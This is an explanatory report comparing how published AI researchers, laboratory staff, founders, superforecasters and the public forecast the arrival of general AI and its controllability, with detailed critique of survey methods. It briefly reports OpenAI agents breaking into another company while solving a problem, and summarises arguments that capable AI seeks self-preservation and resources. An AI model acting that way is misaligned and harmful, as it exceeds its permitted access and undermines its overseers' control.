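# How AI researchers, laboratory insiders and the public differ on how near general AI is and how controllable it will be

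## Who disagrees, and about what?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual tasks at least as well as a capable human. People disagree about when such a system will come and whether anyone will be able to keep it under control. Researchers who publish papers on AI, staff of the companies that build the largest systems, the founders of those companies, professional forecasters and the general public give different answers, sometimes decades apart. There is also much disagreement within each group, which a headline can hide by reducing a survey of thousands of people to a single year.

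A forecast date means little without knowing roughly what AI can do now. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), by September 2026 AI agents (programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision) could answer a user's email, edit documents and make sales calls, with some errors, and AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a further collection of mathematical manuscripts, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 6 October. Agents had also gone wrong on a large scale over the summer, when some 700 of them inside OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem.

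### The five groups

Published researchers are people with papers at the main AI conferences and journals. The best-known surveys of them come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers collected the names of people who had published at any of six leading venues in 2022, reached 18,459 working email addresses, and got answers from 2,778 people, or 15%. Katja Grace and colleagues wrote up the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The organisers selected people for having an accepted paper, regardless of their skill at long-range forecasting or whether they worked at a company that trains the largest models. Most of these researchers do not work at such a company.

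Insiders work, or until recently worked, at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evidence of their views comes from individual statements and from an August 2026 poll by Anthropic of 1,334 of its own staff, which NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* describes.

The founders, here anyone who started or leads a laboratory, form a separate group because they are few, famous and heavily invested. The usual examples are Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. All three have called the technology they are building a grave danger to humanity or civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an advocacy paper, collects these remarks.

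Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers picked for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, and they need no special knowledge of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys them, AI experts and members of the public in an ongoing study called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The public poll that accompanied Anthropic's staff survey covered 10,980 US adults, so it doesn't measure opinion in India or China.

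These groups overlap, and people move between them. Amodei is both a founder and an author of one of the most cited papers on how AI systems improve with size. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had previously worked at OpenAI. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now at the AI Now Institute, where she criticises the industry's predictions of doom. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, have publication records that few can match, but their warnings are far better known than those of a typical conference author.

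*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes LEAP's 339 experts as "spanning industry, academia, and policy", so "the experts" and "the industry" overlap. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises the panel as expecting human-level AI later than company leaders, who predict it between 2026 and 2029. The comparison is fair, but it sets a handful of people who chose to make public predictions against the median answer of a panel that includes people from industry.

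### When it comes, and whether anyone can control it

As early as 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good treated the arrival of general AI and its control as separate questions. He argued that the first machine cleverer than any human would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* notes, that the machine remained sufficiently controllable.

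Controllability means how far people can direct, correct or stop an AI system as it grows more capable. Loss of control means they can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their wishes. Neither idea requires a machine with feelings or malice. AI Impacts presented its respondents with an argument in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The argument is roughly that people give a system a goal that doesn't capture everything they care about, and a sufficiently capable system will then tend to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at any task. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times about a slower way to lose control, in which people delegate more and more decisions to AI as it automates the economy, and give it power by doing so.

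Loss of control is often confused with two other worries, misuse and extinction. A ruler who uses perfectly obedient AI to watch a population has not lost control of it, but the result may still be terrible. Extinction would take more than a loss of control. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that being able to design a deadly virus does not mean being able to make one, since a single step in the wrong order ruins the product. The American public also seems to see some difference between losing control and extinction. In a YouGov poll of October 2025, which SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports, 63% thought it likely that AI would advance beyond human control and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

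The answer also depends on which system the question is about. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend), said in September 2026 that researchers had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he also said the risk from today's models was low.

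A person can combine any view on timing with any view on control:

- Soon, and hard to control. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term"; Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him.
- Soon, and controllable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that general AI by 2027 was plausible and that controlling much smarter systems was an unsolved problem but a solvable one.
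- Late, and hard to control. Russell guessed at about eighty years in *Human Compatible* (2019), a longer wait than most of his colleagues expected, in a book whose whole subject is the problem of control.
- Late, and controllable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and regard it as a tool that people can and should keep under control.

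If general AI arrives early, there will be less time to find a way to control it, so anyone who thinks no such method exists yet has reason to fear an early date. But evidence about when it will arrive is not evidence about how controllable it will be, so proof that progress is fast would not change how much Aschenbrenner and Christiano disagree about control.

### What counts as general AI

Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will take decades to change the economy, while Aschenbrenner gives 2027 as the date for the first capable system. These are different events, but both are called general AI or something close to it.

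The term has no agreed definition because intelligence is not a single quantity with a fixed human level. Current systems are very uneven. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57% on one scale built from tests of human cognition, with serious weakness in long-term memory. Anyone who wants a threshold therefore has to choose which tasks count, whether to include physical work such as plumbing, whether the machine must beat a typical worker or an excellent one, and at what price. Sarma and colleagues list eight definitions, some of which concern things other than performance at work, such as the ability to pursue goals independently, the automation of AI research itself, or an economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

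Three definitions matter most for comparing the groups. OpenAI's charter has the loosest. The AI Impacts surveys use the second, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The third comes from the spring 2026 round of LEAP, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports.

| | OpenAI's charter | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI in LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) |
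|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Most economically valuable work | Every task, except where being human is itself the advantage, as on a jury | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Compared with whom | Humans | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile |
| Physical work | Not specified | Included | Excluded |
| Cost | Not specified | Cheaper than human workers | At most five times the cost of human labor |
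| Must be on sale | Not specified | No, feasibility is enough | Yes |

A system that drafts contracts and designs bridges better than nearly all professionals, but cannot fix a boiler, could meet LEAP's definition. It would fail the HLMI test. Whether it would satisfy OpenAI's charter depends on what "most" means.

AI Impacts also asks some respondents about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Logically, this should come no later than HLMI, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Yet the respondents who got the occupation question gave a combined date 69 years later than those who got the task question. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would make the answers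 consistent. The survey's wording does not support this explanation, since it concerns what machines "could be built" to do. (They also define HLMI in the weaker words of an older survey, as doing most professions about as well as a typical human. Language models drafted most of the RAND text, and the human researchers who checked it seem to have missed this.) The 69-year gap looks much more like a framing effect, a change in answers caused by the wording of the question.

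Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it spreads into ordinary products, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. According to the RAND review, people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* contrasts two well-informed forecasters, Eli Lifland, whose middle estimate for general AI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly that it is several decades away.

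### How to read "50% by 2042"

A forecaster who writes "50% by 2042" means that general AI is as likely as not to exist by 2042, not that it will arrive that year. The other half of the probability covers later dates, possibly centuries later, and may include "never". Two people can both say 50% by 2042 and still disagree about the rest of the forecast. One may be nearly certain that general AI will arrive between 2040 and 2045, while the other gives a 20% chance that it arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance that it never does.

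AI Impacts asked each respondent for three pairs of year and probability, fitted a smooth curve to each set of three, and averaged the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the resulting curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The 20% and 80% dates are nearly eighty years apart. Adamczewski's recommendation to quote two points on the curve, and not just the well-known 2047 midpoint, seems right.

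The middle of a set of forecasts can be a median or a mean, and the choice matters a great deal for dates. The median has half of the answers below it and half above. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers. Suppose five people expect general AI in 2030, 2032, 2035, 2040 and 2500. The median is 2035, but the mean is 2127, which is 87 years from the nearest answer. The gap can be much larger in real surveys. When AI Impacts asked for the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310, according to Adamczewski's tables. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Nobody can forecast arrival in the past, but there is no limit on how late a forecast can be, so a few very large answers can greatly raise the mean.

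Extreme answers distort the mean less when the answers are probabilities, which cannot exceed 100%, but they still distort it. In the same survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly permanent was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. Both figures are correct, so a writer can quote the mean to alarm people or the median to calm them.

Researchers disagree widely about the risk from AI, and even a well-chosen median hides this. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey in which researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment was 10%, but a quarter of them said 1% or less and another quarter said 25% or more.

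Conditions shift a forecast too. In the spring of 2026 LEAP's median expert gave an 80% chance that general AI, in the panel's sense, would exist before 2100, and named 2050 as the middle year if it did. That is not "50% by 2050". Half of 80% is 40%, so the chance by 2050 comes to roughly 40%. (Only roughly, because the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

The format of the answer can also affect people's estimates. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a critical forum post, cites an earlier survey by the institute in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Answers in the form "1 in X" were lower by a factor of 750,000. A ten-year difference between two groups who answered different questions is therefore weak evidence that they disagree.

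### What groups answer, and what others think they answer

In August 2026, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But about a quarter of each group thought that an existing system could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. On research of this kind, at least, the two groups disagree far more about how fast AI will progress than about what it can do now.

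The perceived gap is the difference people think exists. It depends on second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what another group believes, which can be badly wrong even when everyone is sincere. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a first-order belief, while Coxon's claim that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" is a second-order one. Coxon may be well informed, but his claim is one man's report on thousands of colleagues. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he also said executives soften their language for the press and voice their fear in private. If he is right, outsiders who rely on executives' public remarks will underestimate that fear.

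Other evidence would give the same outsiders a more optimistic picture. In 2025, Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the public fears AI is fundamentally uncontrollable while AI experts are deeply optimistic, a "night and day" difference. Pew's experts and Coxon's colleagues are different groups, though newspapers may call both insiders.

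Surveys can also blur what people believe about AI with what they expect others to believe. LEAP's question about general AI is strictly about when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. In an earlier LEAP question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would one day pick each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. After a reader objected in the comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute promised to qualify the wording. The same reader then doubted whether the numbers were probabilities at all. Someone who is sure that progress will be rapid, but expects most colleagues to deny it, would have to give rapid progress a low number.

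## When do published AI researchers expect general AI?

AI Impacts asks researchers for their own forecasts. In its latest round, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042. Researchers answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, compares the results with those of the three earlier rounds. The last two columns of the table show the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

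| Answered in | Venues covered | Response rate | Answers analysed | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

For the first two rounds AI Impacts wrote to people with papers at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the latest round it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at these six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. It then removed the people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. (AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. That can't be right, since the same page gives 2,778 respondents for the round before.)

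The 50% date for HLMI moved earlier between 2016 and 2024, mostly after 2022. In 2016 it was 45 years away (2061), and in 2022 it was 37 years away (2059). AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the timeline as about eight years shorter, which is true of the wait, but six of those years had passed between the surveys and the date itself had moved by only two. Over the next year the date moved twelve years earlier, to 2047. (The published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives thirteen, probably because of rounding.) By December 2024 it had moved another five years, to 2042, which was 18 years away.

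The obvious explanation for the jump after 2022 is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November of that year, between the two rounds. But AI Impacts also expanded its survey from two venues to six in 2023. Some of the twelve-year change could come from asking different people, because conferences with a wider range of AI topics may attract authors with different expectations. The added venues probably don't explain most of the change, because the date moved again in the following round, when the venues stayed the same.

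All of these dates assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", as AI Impacts instructs respondents. Researchers are therefore supposed to leave out any delay they think a war or a long ban on training large models might cause. Without that assumption, their forecast should be somewhat later than 2042.

### An older poll with an earlier date

Researchers' forecasts at the end of 2024 were about the same as those a different set of experts gave twelve years earlier. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The trend towards earlier dates in the table therefore does not extend back to this older poll.

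The two results differ more than they appear to, because Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is a lower bar than HLMI, so the forecast date for it should be earlier.

Their sample matters even more. The four groups were participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of 549 people invited, 170 answered. The general AI conferences supplied 72 of those answers, with a response rate of 65%, compared with 10% in the Greek association. People who attend a conference on general AI have already decided that the subject is worth their time, and their median date was 2040. The median was 2050 for the 29 of the most cited authors who answered, and also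 for the Greek association. The pooled median of 2040 therefore owes a good deal to the keenest group. AI Impacts avoids this selection effect by starting from complete lists of authors.

### From many answers to one date

The 2042 date comes from a calculation, and quite possibly no respondent in the latest round wrote down that year.

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2070.
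2. AI Impacts finds the smooth rising curve that passes closest to these three points. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including years that nobody asked about.
3. For each year, AI Impacts takes the average of everyone's probabilities. These averages form a new curve, and the headline date is the year in which it crosses 50%.

Suppose only three respondents, Anna, Boris and Carla, answer in 2024. Anna and Boris expect HLMI fairly soon, while Carla thinks it will probably take a century.

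| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2028 | 2036 | 2060 |
| Boris | 2029 | 2039 | 2069 |
| Carla | 2049 | 2124 | 2424 |

The simplest summary is the median of the three 50% dates. That is Boris's date, 2039.

Averaging the curves gives a later one. Lognormal curves, a standard way to model waiting times, happen to pass exactly through all nine points and give the following probabilities.

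| Year | Anna | Boris | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 60% | 50% | 4% | 38% |
| 2046 | 76% | 67% | 8% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 85% | 17% | 64% |
| 2124 | 99% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

In 2039 the average probability is only 38%, because Carla's 4% lowers it much more than Anna's 60% raises it. The averaged curve crosses 50% in about 2046, seven years after the median of the three individual 50% dates. A third method, taking the mean of those dates, gives 2066 from the same forecasts.

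The example also shows why averaging curves is reasonable. If Carla had said ten thousand years instead of a hundred, the mean of the dates would be thousands of years away. The averaged curve would still cross 50% in 2048 instead of 2046, because Carla can't contribute less than 0% to the average in any year. Her pessimism makes the average climb very slowly in later years, and respondents like her explain why the real 2023 curve does the same after 2047.

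Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 round, points out that fitting the curves and averaging are separate steps and that both require judgement, which can change the resulting date. In his figures, the median wait among respondents who named a year for a 50% chance of HLMI gives a date of 2043, while the published date was 2047. The two dates are not quite comparable, because the published one also draws on respondents who answered in another format. Either date is defensible, and the four-year difference is almost as large as the change between the 2023 and 2024 rounds.

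Fitting a curve to each researcher's answers can also distort them. AI Impacts has used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through three arbitrary points. If a researcher's three answers fit together badly, the curve doesn't quite match any of them. Gamma curves also eventually rise to 100%, so a researcher who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that machines will never do every task better than people can only be represented as expecting a very late date. This has little effect on the year in which the average crosses 50%, but a large effect on the 80% and 90% dates.

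### Two wordings that move the date

About half of the respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, which AI Impacts calls the fixed-probabilities wording. The other half see a year and estimate the probability, which is the fixed-years wording. A person with firm beliefs about the future would give answers that fit the same probability curve with either wording.

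The fixed-years wording tends to produce later dates. One likely reason is that respondents asked for the probability of general AI within ten or twenty years give a small number because the event sounds extraordinary, while those asked for the year when the probability reaches 50% pick a familiar span such as twenty years. Most of them presumably had no probability curve in mind before the survey and made one up to answer it. AI Impacts pools the answers from both halves of its sample, so its headline date lies between the dates the two wordings would give separately, and a survey that used only the fixed-probabilities wording would report an earlier year.

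AI Impacts assigns the two wordings at random, so the people who get each one differ only by chance in traits such as age, country and opinions. If their answers differ by a lot, the wording must be the reason.

In the latest round, the 50% date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor, 56 years later, although logically full automation should not come later at all. The gap was larger in earlier rounds, at 77 years in 2016, 105 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why the gap is so large, but think that differences in definition and in how the questions were asked account for part of it.

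The contradiction between the two forecasts has a few plausible explanations. Respondents who get the occupation question first consider particular jobs, including that of AI researcher, before considering all jobs together. Thinking about particular jobs brings difficulties to mind, so a researcher who has just tried to imagine a machine doing surgery from start to finish, or doing the researcher's own job, may be more cautious than one who reads "every task" and thinks of tasks that already appear in benchmarks. The word "occupation" may also lead respondents to forecast adoption instead of feasibility. Respondents don't notice the contradiction because none of them sees both questions side by side.

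I would not treat either 2042 or 2098 as the right date, but it is a problem that AI Impacts and the press nearly always lead with the HLMI date. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* states that its date of 2059 leaves out the answers about full automation, and the accompanying summary calls this omission biased. Averaging the two curves in 2023 would have given a date later than 2047, because the HLMI curve only just reaches 50% in 2047, when the full-automation curve is still far below that level.

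The date for HLMI moved by 19 years between 2016 and 2024, a period in which AI went from winning at Go to writing software. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moves it by 56 years. Someone could therefore cite these surveys to show either that researchers now expect general AI soon or that they still think it is far away. The changes over time are better evidence than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts asked almost identical questions in each round and any error caused by the wording is likely to be similar from one round to the next. Since 2022, the date for HLMI has moved 17 years earlier and the date for full automation 66 years earlier, so researchers clearly expect faster progress than they did then.

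### The nine in ten who did not answer

About one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* gives the same proportion. The response rate has halved since 2016, and it is unclear whether it is now too low for the dates respondents gave to be useful.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey's methods, mostly with figures from 2023. It cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A comparable recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. To get a broad range of people to answer, AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95%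 finished the survey.

The response rate is normal for this kind of survey, but it could still bias the results if people who expect HLMI early were more or less willing to answer than people who expect it late. A fairly small difference is enough. Suppose that 40% of published researchers think HLMI more likely than not by 2042, and 12% of them reply. The other 60% think it will take longer, and 8% of them reply. The overall response rate is then close to 10%, and the survey would report an even split among researchers when the true split is 40 to 60.

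Most of AI Impacts' checks address whether people who fear AI answer more often and so raise the estimates of risk. It makes a good case that they don't. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave the same median estimate as everyone else. This defence is weaker for dates. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", so researchers who find such speculation silly could recognise the topic and ignore the email. I can easily believe that sceptics do this more than enthusiasts, which would make the published date too early. But people who expect general AI in three years may also be less willing to spend time on a questionnaire, which would push the date the other way.

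There is almost no direct evidence either way. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a link where they could say why, and twelve used it. Two gave reasons related to their opinions, including that the results would help people campaigning to slow AI down or would draw attention away from other problems. About eighteen thousand people did not reply to the survey, so twelve explanations are too few to learn anything from.

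In 2023, AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many of the people who did not respond. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average person on the list, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited, so even a large difference in their opinions could not have changed the overall result much. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did. If all groups had replied at the same rate, the survey's date would therefore have been slightly earlier, whereas critics usually suspect it would have been later.

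In the 2016 survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Yet both groups published at the same two conferences and read the same papers. Seniority, measured by citations, had no clear relationship with the forecasts. If the forecasts mainly reflected technical knowledge, one would expect them to vary with seniority rather than with where researchers had studied.

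Sarma and colleagues raise another selection effect, which would remain even if everyone invited to a survey responded. People who think AI has great potential are more likely to go into AI research. Someone who decided in graduate school that the approach was a dead end probably chose other work, and so won't be invited.

### Missing laboratory staff and old answers

According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think that researchers at frontier laboratories, which train the largest models, are probably also underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less at the six venues. An OpenAI engineer whose work all stays inside the company, for example, has no recent paper and so is not invited. The survey includes people from industry, but that category covers many companies that use or study AI without training the most capable systems.

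Adding the missing laboratory staff would probably make the date earlier, but only by a few years. If insiders had made up a further tenth of the 2023 sample and had all been sure of HLMI by 2035, the other nine-tenths would need to reach only about 44% for the overall average to reach 50%. They do so three or four years before 2047, the published date. Even this extreme assumption moves the date less than a change of wording does. Thin coverage of laboratory staff is a good reason not to treat these surveys as the view of "the people building AI", but it can't explain why most published researchers gave later dates than the heads of the laboratories.

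The effect of the delay is harder to quantify. When AI Impacts published the 2042 date, the answers were 21 months old. They predate almost everything the public argued about in 2026, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A newspaper that presents the result as what researchers think in autumn 2026 is misleading its readers, even if unintentionally.

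The survey series has four points and one big jump, so I don't think it supports extrapolating the 50% date to the present. The pace of change between the last two rounds would put that date in the mid-2030s by now, while the pace from 2016 to 2022 would leave it at 2041. Both dates have probably moved earlier again, as they did in each of the last two rounds, but nobody will know by how much until AI Impacts repeats the survey.

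### Are current methods enough?

Every forecast date depends on a view about what remains to be done. Most progress since about 2018 has come from scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. If scaling and the methods around it are enough, reaching general AI will largely take money and time, but if a new idea is needed, the date depends on when someone has it.

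In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, asked 475 people, most of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce general AI. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Researchers who think scaling alone will fail can still expect someone to find the missing ideas within ten years, particularly with so many people looking for them. The result therefore doesn't prove that researchers think general AI is far off, though it is often quoted as proof. What counts as a "current approach" also changes as laboratories add techniques to their models, and two researchers can disagree about whether a system from 2026 is a scaled-up version of one from 2023 or something new.

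In a small poll from October 2026, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI, Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% thought such a system already existed, 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five years. Only 4% thought it impossible. Yet 52% also said general AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% thought current methods were sufficient and 26% thought they might be.

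Two-thirds of the respondents believed that general AI existed or would arrive within five years, and more than half believed that it required a breakthrough, so at least 18% must have believed both. Those respondents did not think that needing a breakthrough meant a long wait.

The middle respondent in this poll expected general AI in three to five years, roughly 2029 to 2031, more than a decade before the AI Impacts date. But the Cybernews definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, and Cybernews offered ranges of years to choose from, while AI Impacts asked for probabilities. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference comes from researchers changing their minds since December 2024.

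The sample is also weak. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move a result near 50% by about ten percentage points in either direction, even assuming, generously, that they were a random selection of researchers. Respondents needed only to have contributed to a preprint, a paper that has not been peer reviewed.

Some of the answers are odd, too. About 23 people said that general AI already exists, but only 20 said that current methods are enough to reach it, so at least three said it exists without also saying that current methods are enough. Six percent said that superintelligence, a system far better than the best human experts across many fields, is already here. They probably understood the term more loosely than Cybernews did, or were clicking through quickly.

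## Do researchers expect to be able to control it?

Most published researchers think a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction is unlikely, but they don't rule it out. In AI Impacts' latest survey, the median respondent put the chance at 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean answer was 18.3%, as Portfolio reports. Most of AI Impacts' questions about risk are broader than whether people can control AI, though newspapers often treat the results as an answer to that question.

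### One outcome, three questions

AI Impacts asks each respondent one of three randomly chosen versions of its question. The outcome in all three is "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause varies, and one version sets a time limit. The medians below are from the 2023 round, which Grace and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

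| Cause of the outcome | Deadline | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 5% |
| "future AI advances" | Within 100 years | 5% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% |

The last figure should not be the highest, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. The higher figure is almost certainly another framing effect. Respondents probably find a disaster easier to imagine when they read about a specific route to it than when they read only about "advances".

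AI Impacts also asks every respondent to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). Researchers answered the same question in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). According to AI Impacts, the median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, while the forecast date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier over the same period.

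The highest answers raise the mean to nearly twice the median. About a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Given how low the other answers were, that quarter must have averaged between 37% and 62% for the overall mean to reach 18%, so their answers account for more than half of the mean.

Researchers have probably become somewhat more worried, but by less than the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% suggests. People answer in round numbers, so the median tends to jump from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if two in a hundred had answered 5% instead. The mean for the general version rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

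*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the same question. Their median answer was 10.0%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. The models' training data probably include published polls of experts, so a chatbot is likely to repeat the survey result, and the agreement is not independent evidence.

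### What a 5% answer leaves out

In January 2024, headlines about the 2023 round reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. That 5% also covered permanent disempowerment, which could mean that billions of people live on but never again decide anything important. AI Impacts does not ask respondents to split their probability between the two outcomes.

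The two versions about "AI advances" also don't specify who or what does the damage. A respondent may be thinking of an AI system that escapes its developers' control, or of a government that uses an obedient one to engineer a plague.

A low answer also doesn't always mean that a researcher is confident people can control AI. Suppose one researcher thinks AI has only a one in ten chance of ever becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, but that if it does, people will fail to control it half the time. Another is certain that such AI is coming and gives people a 95% chance of controlling it. Both should answer 5%, though the first is far more pessimistic about control. To tell them apart, AI Impacts would have to ask how likely disaster is if general AI arrives.

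Many researchers presumably make the number up on the spot, as with the dates. Their answers still refute the claim that nobody who works in AI takes the danger seriously, and AI Impacts defends the question partly on that ground. But the answers are much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

### The alignment problem and safety research

AI Impacts comes closer to asking about control when it presents Stuart Russell's argument about capable systems with badly specified goals. It then asks whether this is an important problem, how hard it is, and how valuable it is to work on today compared with other problems in AI. In 2023, 41% called it "very important", according to *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the results. Most respondents also thought it harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now. Those answers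 make sense together for someone who expects HLMI in the 2040s and thinks the problem will be easier to study once the systems exist, but much less sense for someone who expects HLMI in 2030.

Support for safety research has grown. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 47% of respondents wanted society to give it higher priority. The figure was 68% in a separate survey of machine-learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), and 72% in AI Impacts' latest round. Because far more people work on AI safety now than in 2016, respondents who ask for "more" today are asking for a larger total effort than those who gave the same answer then.

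But these majorities don't show that researchers fear losing control. The 2021 survey defined safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at following their operator's intentions. A researcher who worries only that a driverless car will misread a road sign would also want more safety in this sense.

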